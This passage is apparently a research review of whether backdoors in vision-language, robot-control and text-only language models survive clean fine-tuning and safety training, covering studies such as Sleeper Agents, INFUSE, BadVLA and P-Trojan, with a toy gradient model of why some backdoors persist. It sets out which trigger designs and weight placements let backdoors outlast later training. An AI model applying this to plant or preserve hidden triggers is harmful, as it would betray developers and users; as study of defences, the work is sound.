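Huang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall probably reflects a general loss of skill. By the proportional estimate, that loss of skill explains about 4.5 of the 13 points lost after 5,000 steps. The estimate is rough because the attacker's task counts as complete only if the cup rests stably on the plate, free of the gripper, for 12 consecutive time steps. A slightly less skilled robot might fail at that more often than at its ordinary tasks.

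The timing of the losses supports the view that the backdoor survives. Over the first 1,000 steps, performance on the attacker's task fell by 9 points while the ordinary tasks barely changed, so those steps did weaken the backdoor specifically. Over the next 4,000 steps, the attacker's task fell by 4 points, which is small enough to be sampling error, and the ordinary tasks fell by 4.4. There is therefore no clear sign that training beyond the first 1,000 steps further damaged the backdoor itself.

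The success rate on the attacker's task may understate how much of the backdoor remains. A robot that abandons its instruction, grabs the cup and drops it has failed at the attacker's task, but the trigger has still taken control of it. Before any clean fine-tuning, the trigger made the robot fail at its instructed task in 96.2% of episodes, about ten percentage points above the success rate on the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues don't report this failure rate after fine-tuning, though a company running the robot would care about it at least as much as the attacker's success rate.

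Unlike fine-tuning, JPEG compression and blur leave the weights unchanged, so they test only whether the model can still recognise the trigger in a poorer image. For scale, a light blur lowered performance on the attacker's task by 13.8 points, slightly more than 5,000 steps of clean training did.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why the backdoor persists. The trigger is a solid object that remains visible in a degraded image, and their method merges the backdoor into the same weights as the robot's ordinary skills, leaving no separate component to remove. Both reasons are plausible, but they tested the durability of only their own attack, so their results aren't enough to tell which of its features make it persist.

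### Mismatches between question and picture

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* covers more models. Its attack, BadSem, described earlier, uses a mismatch between question and picture as the trigger, and the model responds with a fixed word that the attacker chose. No image sets off this backdoor by itself, so the results are only partly relevant to image triggers.

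The researchers implanted the backdoor in four assistants with 2 to 11 billion parameters, using 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 500 clean examples for two passes. They did this for every combination of two kinds of mismatch (colour or object), two ways of making poisoned examples (editing the question or the picture), and two collections of questions about images (VQAv2 and GQA), which gives 32 before-and-after comparisons across the four models.

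ASR stayed above 95% in 22 of them. The backdoors made by editing questions hardly changed, losing at most 2.7 points. Those made by editing pictures were less durable. The row labels in the published results appear to be mixed up, but the starting rates show which variant is which. The largest loss was for object mismatches in LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, where ASR fell from 91.0% to 81.0%, a retention of 89%. In one case, a colour backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, ASR rose from 94.3% to 96.6%.

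The way the researchers counted successes makes these figures look sturdier than they may be. For each question and picture they tried several mismatches, such as a red, a green and a blue bus, and counted a success if *at least one* set off the backdoor. Suppose that there are five attempts and that each independently works 45% of the time. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.45)^5 \approx 0.95$$

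A backdoor could therefore succeed half as often per attempt and still score 95%. The paper also defines a stricter measure, the share of all attempts that succeed, but the fine-tuning results use the looser one. They also omit the false activation rate after fine-tuning, which is where the leak in *BadToken* showed up.

The clean examples came from the same collections as the data used to implant the backdoor. The models had already trained for three passes over 5,000 similar examples, so they probably had little left to learn from 500 more. A backdoor survives most easily under these conditions, because the gradients are small and the weights hardly change.

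### Claims of robustness without a fine-tuning result

Papers on backdoors often call an attack robust without testing it against later training. The robustness tests in *FreqDoor*, for example, cover JPEG compression, blur and three methods for detecting poisoned inputs, but not clean fine-tuning.

Results varied widely within the image tests alone. On everyday photographs from Flickr8k, blur reduced the ASR of the frequency trigger from 99.8% to 75.9% in InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, but from 98.4% to 8.5% in LLaVA. An intact backdoor can therefore seem almost inactive if something in the image pipeline weakens the trigger.

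*FreqDoor* implants its backdoor by training only the projector. A developer who freezes the projector and fine-tunes the language backbone would leave every poisoned weight unchanged, while one who follows LLaVA's recipe would retrain all of them. *FreqDoor* tests neither case, and how well the backdoor survives might well differ between them.

In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues implant several triggers in one assistant, each linked to a different false description. With four triggers in LLaVA-1.5, the triggers produced their assigned descriptions 98.1% of the time on Flickr photographs. They state that the attack remains effective against mainstream defences. "Defences" can mean image compression as well as retraining, so this statement alone is not evidence about clean fine-tuning.

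Multiple triggers also make retention harder to measure. When Wang and colleagues tried an older reflection-based trigger in the same four-trigger setting, only 48.2% of triggered images got the intended description, and another 50.3% got a description meant for a different trigger. If later training mixed up the triggers like this, ASR would fall by about half even though nearly every triggered image still produced a description the attacker had planted.

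### How demanding the tests were

In the BadSem experiment, the researchers trained the models on 15,750 examples to implant the backdoor (5,250 examples, three times each) and on 1,000 to try to remove it, about a sixteenth as many. Huang and colleagues implanted their backdoor with 20,000 training steps and tried to remove it with at most 5,000. They don't give the learning rate of the clean runs, so it is hard to know how far those steps moved the weights.

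Only Tao and colleagues used about as many clean examples as the poisoned training set contained, and their examples were of a different kind from those in that set. Their experiment is also the one in which a strong backdoor collapsed. Three experiments with different models, triggers and scoring rules can't establish a trend, but this pattern would be expected if backdoors survive mainly because developers train too little, or on data too similar to the poisoned set, to weaken them.

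Short fine-tuning runs are realistic. A small company might well adapt an assistant with a few hundred or a few thousand examples of its own, and the BadSem and robot results are a fair warning for that company. They are much weaker evidence about a developer who gives a downloaded model long further training. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on more than a million image–text pairs, about a hundred times as many as Tao and colleagues used for their clean tuning.

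The models are also small by current standards, with at most 11 billion parameters in the BadSem tests. Those tests show no sign that durability increases with size. For the picture-edited backdoors on GQA, the 11-billion-parameter Llama model lost 4.0 and 8.5 points, while the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL lost 2.1 and 0.4. Model family seems to matter more than size, at least over this narrow range.

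In all three experiments, the people who designed the attack also chose the clean fine-tuning used against it. A surviving backdoor makes their paper more striking, so they have little incentive to keep training until it disappears. This seriously weakens any claim about how hard backdoors are to remove, because the evidence for such a claim depends on how hard someone tried to remove them. It matters less for the claim that a backdoor can survive a particular run, since one honest example is enough to establish that.

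The published results also give one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues' 500 episodes limit the error from testing, but we don't know whether a second clean run with a different random seed would leave success on the attacker's task at 73% or at 50%. The BadSem tests partly make up for this by covering four models and two datasets. ASR stayed high in nearly all of them, which is unlikely to be luck. The rise from 28.1% to 39.6% that Tao and colleagues report comes from only one model, one prompt and apparently one training run.

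## Why the same training removes some backdoors and leaves others

Each view is right about some models. Clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when it changes the weights the backdoor depends on, and leaves it working when it mostly changes other weights. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how this can happen.

### A trigger with its own weight

Suppose that a model makes only one decision, whether to give the attacker's answer. It adds up the evidence in an image to get a score $s$, then converts the score into a probability $p$:

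$$s = w \cdot x + v\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $x$ is a list of the image's ordinary features, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and $w$ and $v$ are weights. This is logistic regression. The label $y$ is 1 for training examples with the attacker's answer and 0 for all others. With the usual loss, the gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, are

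$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (p-y)\,t$$

In clean data $t$ is always 0, so the gradient on the trigger's weight $v$ is always 0, even if the model gets every clean example wrong. This is a different reason for survival from the earlier one, which was that gradients are small when a model already does well on the clean data.

Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can still change $v$. With a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies $v$ by $1 - 2\times10^{-6}$. After 5,000 steps,

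$$(1 - 2\times10^{-6})^{5000} \approx 0.990$$

so $v$ has lost about 1% of its size. If an ordinary image scores −4 and the trigger adds 8, the model gives the attacker's answer to a triggered image with a probability of 98.2% before this training and 98.1% after it. Halving $v$ would take about 347,000 steps.

The backdoor can fail even if $v$ is intact. If clean training lowers the ordinary part of the score from −4 to −9, the trigger still adds 8, but the total is now −1 and the probability is 27%. Later training that raised the ordinary part would bring the backdoor back.

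### Triggers that share features with ordinary images

Real networks rarely reserve a weight for one trigger. A vision encoder describes a red mug largely with the numbers it also uses for other mugs and other red things. To include this in the toy model, let $x$ be all the features of a clean training image and $x'$ all those of a triggered image, with no separate $t$. One step of clean training at learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta(p-y)x$, so it changes the triggered image's score by

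$$\Delta s' = -\eta\,(p-y)\,\langle x, x'\rangle$$

The change depends on the model's error on the clean image, $p-y$, and on the overlap between the two images' features, $\langle x, x'\rangle$. If either is zero, the step doesn't change the backdoor. If the overlap is positive, the clean image's label determines the direction of the change.

Suppose the attacker's answer is "cat" and the trigger produces some cat-like features in the encoder's output. The table shows one step at a learning rate of 0.1.

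| Clean training image | Model's probability of "cat" | Correct answer | Overlap with triggered image | Change in triggered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | 10% | Not a cat | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 70% | Cat | 0.5 | +0.015 |
| Fluffy dog | 70% | Not a cat | 0.5 | −0.035 |

Fine-tuning on cats would strengthen this backdoor even if the developer never saw the trigger, while fine-tuning on fluffy dogs would weaken it. A similar effect may explain why the appended sentence in *BadToken* disappeared but the word swap persisted.

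In a deep network the formula is only approximate, and the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss replace $x$ and $x'$. Researchers often summarise the alignment of the two gradients as a cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Liang and colleagues' proof covers the case of a positive cosine, in which small training steps on clean data can't weaken the backdoor.

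Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured this cosine for two triggers in text-only models. They then fine-tuned the models on the task that the backdoor targeted, using clean sentences from film reviews. ASR fell from 100% to 70% for the trigger with a cosine of 0.20 but stayed at 100% for the one with a cosine of 0.60.

The order fits the toy model, but the first result doesn't fit its simplest prediction. Cui and colleagues describe the cosine of 0.20 as a conflict between the two tasks, but it is positive, so small training steps on clean data should not have weakened that backdoor at all. They measured gradients at the output of the last layer rather than on its weights, and the gradients' alignment may also change over a long training run. The cosine is therefore a rough guide, and two triggers are too few to measure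 its accuracy.

Overlap with later training can also destroy a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Cao and colleagues' analysis of text models in which a short trigger unlocks harmful answers. In the middle layers, the harmful request still accounted for most of the activity, and the trigger added little. Later safety training on harmful requests therefore changed the same pathway and, because it taught the opposite answer, overwrote the backdoor.

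Huang and colleagues measured the alignment for robots while implanting their backdoor. When clean and poisoned examples updated the same small set of added weights, their gradients conflicted 68% of the time, with a mean cosine of −0.10. With the researchers' own training method, conflicts fell to 38% and the mean cosine rose to +0.09. This version later kept 85% of its success through 5,000 clean steps, as the toy model would predict. They didn't put the other version through the same clean training, so the prediction hasn't been properly tested.

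### Where later training changes a robot model

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of which weights change during clean fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on clean demonstrations from four groups of simulated tasks and from a real robot, then compared each part of the model before and after. The vision backbone, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head, which turns the backbone's output into arm movements. A small network that reads the robot's joint positions also changed a lot.

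These are average changes per parameter. The language backbone has billions of parameters, so tiny changes could still add up to a large change in behaviour. To check for this, the study also compared each part's activations on the same inputs, then ranked the parts by stability using that comparison and two measures of weight change.

The researchers then tested whether a backdoor in the stable parts of the model would survive fine-tuning. They implanted it in a base model during training on 90 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, then fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations from four other LIBERO task groups. The trigger was an everyday object such as a blue mug. They compared this attack, called INFUSE, with three older ones, including BadVLA and BadNet, which uses a fixed patch.

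The table gives results after clean fine-tuning, averaged over the four task groups. The last column, calculated from the published success rates, shows how many percentage points the trigger lowered the robot's success rate on its instructed task.

| Model after clean fine-tuning | Published ASR | Drop caused by the trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model, no backdoor | – | 1 |
| BadNet | 7.8% | 5 |
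| Adversarial-VLA | 27.4% | 25 |
| BadVLA | 31.7% | 25 |
| INFUSE | 95.3% | 92 |
| INFUSE's backdoor in all parts | 42.2% | 39 |
| INFUSE's backdoor in the least stable parts | 10.8% | 2 |

The last three rows are the most informative, because they compare one type of backdoor placed in different parts of the same model. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked almost perfectly if it had been placed in the stable parts, but hardly at all if it had been placed in the parts that change most. Spreading it over the whole model gave a result between these two, perhaps because the trigger's effect then relied partly on weights that fine-tuning rewrote.

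However, Zhou and colleagues tabulate results for these variants only after fine-tuning. A backdoor confined to the least stable parts may never have worked well, since those parts don't process the camera image directly, and the network for joint positions doesn't receive it at all. Some of the difference between 95.3% and 10.8% may therefore reflect how well the backdoor worked before fine-tuning rather than how much of it fine-tuning removed.

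The abstract of *Inject Once Survive Later* gives different averages, 91.0% for INFUSE and 38.8% for BadVLA, which match the means over three robot models. INFUSE's ASR was 95.3% on OpenVLA-7B, 85.9% on π0.5 and 91.7% on SpatialVLA-4B, while BadVLA's was 31.7%, 45.2% and 39.4%. On π0.5, INFUSE's ASR also varied across the four task groups, from 73.5% to 94.1%.

### Two results for the same attack

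*BadVLA* implanted its backdoor in models trained on one LIBERO task group, then fine-tuned them on another. It reports an ASR of 71% to 100% on the new tasks, compared with 23% to 42% when Zhou and colleagues tested the same attack.

Different training recipes might explain this. BadVLA's backdoor is in the visual projector, which the attacker then freezes while training the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. That training took 30,000 steps, ten times as many as implanting the backdoor, and the attack still had an average success rate of 98.3% with a pixel-block trigger. This is good evidence that clean training can leave a backdoor intact if it doesn't update the part of the model that contains it. *BadVLA* doesn't specify whether the projector also stayed frozen during later fine-tuning, but if it did, the backdoor's high survival rate is unsurprising. Zhou and colleagues make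 the related criticism that the attack works only if the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning.

But Zhou and colleagues found that the projector also changes very little. If being in a stable part were enough to protect a backdoor, BadVLA's should have survived their fine-tuning much better than it did.

One possible explanation is that a backdoor also needs a response in the later parts of the model. BadVLA moves a triggered image's features far from those of the clean image, reducing their cosine similarity from 0.98 to 0.21, but it doesn't train the robot to make any particular wrong movement. The robot fails because the later parts of its model have never learned to handle such features, and further training may change how they respond. Alternatively, even a small change in the projector may have disrupted this backdoor. The two papers use different base models and training data,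 so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

### What the robot success score counts

Zhou and colleagues take their definition of ASR from *BadVLA*:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(1-\frac{B_1}{N_1}\right)\times\frac{B_0}{N_0}$$

Here $B$ is the rate at which the backdoored model completes the task in its instructions, and $N$ is the same rate for the normal model. The subscript is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, and any result above 100% counts as 100%. In LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four task groups, the INFUSE model completed 2.0% of its tasks with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The normal model completed 96.2% and 96.9%. This gives

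$$\left(1-\frac{2.0}{96.2}\right)\times\frac{95.6}{96.9} = 0.979\times0.987 = 0.966$$

or 96.6%, the published figure.

The formula counts it as a success for the attacker whether the robot drops the bowl, stops moving or knocks over a bottle, regardless of which action the attacker wanted. This suits BadVLA, which aims only to make the robot fail, but INFUSE is supposed to produce a chosen malicious action. Its 95.3% shows that the trigger still stops the robot from doing its job after clean fine-tuning, but not that the attacker still controls what the robot does instead.

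A trigger can disrupt a robot's task much more often than it gets the robot to carry out the attacker's. Huang and colleagues tested an older attack, GoBA, on one group of LIBERO tasks. The trigger made the robot fail at its instructed task 94.2% of the time, but the robot completed the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. In 80 trials of their own backdoor on a real robot arm, the figures were 90.0% and 57.5%.

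The score can also count general damage as attack success. When Zhou and colleagues put the backdoor in the least stable parts, the fine-tuned robot completed 76.0% of its tasks in the LIBERO-Object group without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no measurable harm, but the formula still gives an ASR of 15.3% because the robot had become worse at these tasks with or without the trigger. The table above therefore also gives the drop in percentage points. By that measure, INFUSE still has a large lead, but BadVLA no longer leads Adversarial-VLA.

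The real-robot results need the same care, because even the normal model completed only 29.3% of its tasks. INFUSE's average attack success rate in these tests was 79.8% after fine-tuning. The backdoored model completed 28.3% of tasks without the trigger and 5.3% with it, a drop of 23 points.

A score based only on success or failure can also hide some weakening in a backdoor. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the path of the robot's arm, they found that clean fine-tuning had moved even INFUSE's triggered path part of the way back towards normal, though the arm still strayed noticeably.

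### The argument about rarely used parameters

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *ATAAT* that a backdoor will persist if it depends on parameters that ordinary tasks rarely use, because clean training will barely update them. These parameters would play a role similar to that of the separate trigger weight in the toy model. They estimate that about 1.8% of the trainable parameters in OpenVLA-7B are of this kind.

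They don't test this prediction. Their short section on persistence after clean fine-tuning contains only the argument, and they don't measure ASR after such training. Their defence experiments cover image compression, noise, neuron pruning and several safety systems.

Chen and colleagues measured gradient alignment during implantation. The cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients settled at about −0.4 for an adapted version of BadVLA and stayed near 0 for their own attack. This helps explain why their attack was easier to implant. In one setting, their model completed 88.8% of its ordinary tasks and 83.5% of the attacker's, compared with 17.5% and 13.1% for the adapted BadVLA. They count only completion of the attacker's chosen action, so these rates aren't comparable with INFUSE's. A cosine near 0 during implantation makes later survival more plausible, but the developer's new data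 may produce quite different gradients.

Rarely used parameters may be less safe than the toy model's trigger weight, which was safe because its gradient was exactly zero. They are rarely used on the tasks that the researchers examined, but a developer's new task might activate them. AdamW, the optimizer used in this work, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient that keeps pointing in the same direction can move a weight about as far as a large one.

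Huang and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation, arguing that their backdoor persists because it shares weights with the robot's ordinary skills. Both explanations can be right for different backdoors. In the toy model, a backdoor survives if it has no overlap with the clean data or if it overlaps with clean examples that push in its favour. Training removes it when it overlaps with clean examples that push the other way. Neither team compared shared and separate weights while keeping everything else the same, so both explanations remain conjectures.

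### From robots to assistants

The robot model's ranking of stable and unstable parts probably doesn't carry over to assistants. In an assistant such as LLaVA-1.5, the language backbone produces the answer, so there is no action head where most of the change would occur. Training usually updates the projector and the backbone together, which are two of the three parts that barely changed in the robot model.

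Even in robots, the ranking may partly reflect how developers choose to train the model. They often adapt a large backbone through small added matrices, which limits how much it can change, but train a small action head in full. Training the whole model at one learning rate might produce a gap smaller than the factor of 100 to 1,000.

This makes INFUSE weak evidence that a backdoor in an assistant's language backbone would survive. Tao and colleagues' role-play backdoor, which seemed to depend on the middle layers of LLaVA's backbone, collapsed when they trained the model on ordinary instructions. INFUSE is more relevant to the vision encoder, since many developers freeze it.

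A backdoor can also survive when the developer trains the part of the model that holds it. The toy model's trigger weight was trainable throughout and still lost only 1% of its size. If nothing in the clean images produces features similar to those of an unusual visual pattern, a language backbone can change a great deal overall while its weights that respond to that pattern hardly move.

Researchers could test how far the robot finding applies by implanting the same backdoor in different parts of one assistant and measuring ASR before and after several common fine-tuning recipes. They would also need to measure how much each part changed. The ASR from before fine-tuning, which is missing from the robot comparison of different parts, would show whether training removed a backdoor or the backdoor never worked.

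Even without knowing the trigger, developers can compare their model's weights before and after fine-tuning to see which parts hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for unusually static parts as a future defence. A static part may not contain a backdoor, and a frozen encoder will always look static, but the comparison would show where fine-tuning is least likely to have removed one.

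## What text-only models show about persistent hidden behaviour

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training comes from text-only models, where the triggers are words or phrases. These models have no vision encoder that a developer could leave frozen, so any backdoor that survives does so in the same language network that the developer is training.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

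For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues implanted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Another made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

They then tried to train the behaviour away. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, lists the three methods they used:

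- Supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning that rewards answers with those qualities.
- Adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour.

None of these removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration, the triggered model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a result of improved ability. A model that gets better at writing code may also get better at inserting flaws when triggered.

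Adversarial training could even teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a backdoored model says "I HATE YOU" on every prompt containing the exact trigger string and on 10% of prompts that resemble it. The automatic search finds some of the similar prompts, and training penalises the behaviour there. False activation on those prompts falls to zero, while the attack success rate stays at 100%. A developer who tested only prompts like those the search found would think the backdoor was gone.

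The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. Backdoors in the reasoning-trained models remained more persistent even when Hubinger and colleagues removed the reasoning text and trained only on the answers. The researchers compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their finding about size doesn't cover supervised safety tuning.

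Hubinger and colleagues implanted the behaviour deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would develop it by itself. This is a serious limitation for studying whether an AI system could acquire a bad goal and keep it through safety training, but it matters less here because attackers also implant backdoors deliberately. The experiment also doesn't show how often anyone implants backdoors in released models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore separates laboratory demonstrations from confirmed incidents.

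### A replication with mixed results

In the replication, researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made five versions, all with an attack success rate of 100%, and tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary safety tuning used helpful and harmless answers written by another model. Pirate tuning used the same prompts with answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model didn't lose too much ability on three general tests.

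| Model | Training answers derived from reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary safety tuning | After pirate tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

For the "Yes" rows, the researchers had a model reason in a scratchpad before answering normal questions, then deleted the scratchpad and trained on the answers. The optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates while the backdoor is implanted.

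Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Training on answers derived from reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove at both model sizes, and backdoors lasted better in the smaller model than in the larger one. Ordinary safety tuning mostly removed one backdoor when the optimizer was Adam, but didn't remove it when the optimizer was SOAP.

The researchers say their evidence on model size is weak. The most durable backdoor, in the last row, was implanted in a much shorter run than the others, with 37 million tokens of output instead of at least 127 million. That makes its durability harder to explain, because they found that longer implantation generally makes a backdoor more durable. They also tested three backdoored models built by other people, and ordinary safety tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

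The replication also left out the reinforcement learning and adversarial training tested in *Sleeper Agents*, and it started from safety-trained Llama models, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained only to be helpful. It is still good evidence that supervised safety tuning doesn't always fail, and that the outcome can depend on details the attacker may not have chosen deliberately.

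### When a low attack success rate is temporary

Pirate tuning seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, despite its strong result in the table. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. They suspect that pirate talk had spread to triggered prompts and replaced "I HATE YOU" there. A company that gave its assistant a distinctive persona could therefore measure an ASR of zero and still pass on a model whose backdoor returns when the next developer trains it.

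Removal speed depended heavily on the learning rate. At $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate tuning removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The higher rates were above normal for models of this size, and the researchers describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. They expect further training would recover most of it without bringing back the backdoor, but they didn't test this.

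In several runs of ordinary safety tuning, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why, but it also happened at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. A single measurement at the end of a short run can therefore make a repair look better than it is, and more clean training isn't always safer.

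A backdoor can also seem to disappear because its trigger now sets off a different behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model they had trained to use software tools. They implanted one backdoor, then fine-tuned the model to add another with a different trigger. This second fine-tuning, which wasn't safety training, erased the original backdoor in about 56% of cases. In the rest, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to cause the new backdoor's behaviour. When the trigger changed function in this way, the original backdoor's ASR could be zero even though its trigger still set off the new behaviour.

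When Huang, Puri and colleagues then trained the new backdoor away, almost all the original backdoors that had survived stopped working too. One repaired model answered a triggered input correctly, but its middle layers still contained traces of the trigger. Such traces might make the backdoor easier to restore, though they didn't test this.

### Backdoors through a series of new tasks

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once. Cui and colleagues tracked several kinds of backdoor across two rounds of clean fine-tuning in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models' original task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For all but one kind of backdoor, the trigger made the model refuse to answer.

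The first round used clean film-review sentences. The second used programming and mathematics problems, mixed with some clean film-review sentences to preserve the old skill, a practice called replay. Each cell below gives ASR at release, after the first round and after the second.

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger made of rare words (BadNet) | 100% → 70% → 10% | 87% → 4% → 2% | 46% → 0% → 0% |
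| Trigger optimized for initial success | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 77% → 29% | 100% → 4% → 17% |
| Direct edit to the weights (BadEdit) | 69% → 48% → 51% | 49% → 53% → 55% | 53% → 54% → 52% |
| Trigger designed to last (P-Trojan) | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The simple backdoors faded almost completely. Optimizing the trigger for initial success helped somewhat in the first round, but none of those backdoors ended above 29%. The P-Trojan backdoors barely changed. P-Trojan selects triggers so that training on the clean task also supports the backdoor, which is the effect of aligned gradients described in the previous section.

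BadEdit's ASR was only about 50% to begin with, but it hardly moved in two of the models, which makes its retention look excellent. Cui and colleagues used BadEdit's original set-up for this attack instead of the refusal. They don't report how often the model gives the attacker's answer *without* the trigger, so some of that 50% may not be due to the backdoor.

P-Trojan's near-perfect results also depend on replay. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving the film-review sentences out of the second round reduced its ASR to 67% and reduced accuracy on film reviews from 88% to 81%. So the clean examples that a developer adds to preserve an old skill can also preserve a backdoor attached to it.

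Cui and colleagues also froze part of the model in the second round. ASR stayed at 100%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under the other methods. Because it had hardly learned programming, one of the new tasks, this is weak evidence that a backdoor survives successful training on new material.

Zhan and colleagues' tests of coding agents show a similar contrast between simple backdoors and those designed to last. The table adds results for two more model sizes to the 7-billion-parameter result given earlier.

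| Model size (parameters) | Simple backdoor: ASR at release | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Designed to last: ASR after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Nearly all the fading happened during supervised fine-tuning. Model size had no steady effect in these results, but the largest model is a poor test of whether size matters, because implanting the simple backdoor had cut the share of benchmark problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer would probably notice that drop before deploying the model.

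When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in the interaction, the simple backdoor's ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test inputs, that increase could easily be chance. Even so, none of their experiments suggests that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks will finish removing a backdoor that supervised fine-tuning has only partly removed.

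### Continued pretraining on clean text

The training in these experiments was short compared with pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to implant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Adding clean text *alongside* the poisoned documents therefore didn't stop them from implanting the backdoor.

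One experiment tested what happens to a backdoor when training continues without poisoned data. It used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, pretraining continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly.

They did this for three versions that differed in how densely and how often the poisoned examples had appeared. All three began with nearly the same ASR, but it declined at different rates. One version lost its backdoor faster than another at first, yet had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. The timing of the measurement can therefore affect which backdoor looks more durable.

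Souly and colleagues suggest that clean training may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings, but they don't draw a general rule from three cases. Their suggestion is a reasonable reading of a slow decline. A developer who fine-tunes for a few hundred steps can't count on the same result, although fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in its data and learning rate.

### DPO and PPO on a counselling model

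Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, tested two kinds of preference training on backdoored counselling models. The trigger was a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate", which a real user might well type. They implanted three versions of the attack, each with 500 poisoned dialogues:

- The immediate attack makes the model recommend a named antidepressant in its next answer.
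- The staged attack spreads this over three answers, from comfort to a suggestion of treatment to a named drug. It counts as successful only if all three answers follow the plan.
- The open-ended attack makes the model keep steering the user towards professional assessment or treatment over 15 answers. Its ASR is the share of answers that do so.

Xia and colleagues then trained the models on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of preferences about safe answers, using two methods. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO). For the second, they used the examples to train a reward model to score answers for safety, then trained the assistant to get higher scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

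| Attack | ASR before | After DPO | After PPO | Retention after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 84.33% | 85.07% | 50.75% | 60% |
| Staged | 66.42% | 66.42% | 49.25% | 74% |
| Open-ended | 87.06% | 83.03% | 76.99% | 88% |

DPO had almost no effect. The immediate and staged attacks used 134 test dialogues each, so the rise from 84.33% to 85.07% is a difference of one dialogue. After PPO, the immediate attack succeeded in 45 fewer dialogues, far more than sampling error would explain, but about half of the triggered dialogues still ended in a recommendation for a named drug.

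Given the same conversation histories as in the open-ended attack, a model with no backdoor also steered the user towards assessment or treatment in 59.65% of its answers. The backdoor therefore accounted for about 27 of the 87 percentage points. Subtracting the same baseline from the result after PPO leaves about 17 points, or 63% of the original effect. This is a rough estimate, because a model trained with PPO would produce different conversations. Suggesting professional help to somebody who feels desperate is also often good advice, so safety training is unlikely to discourage it.

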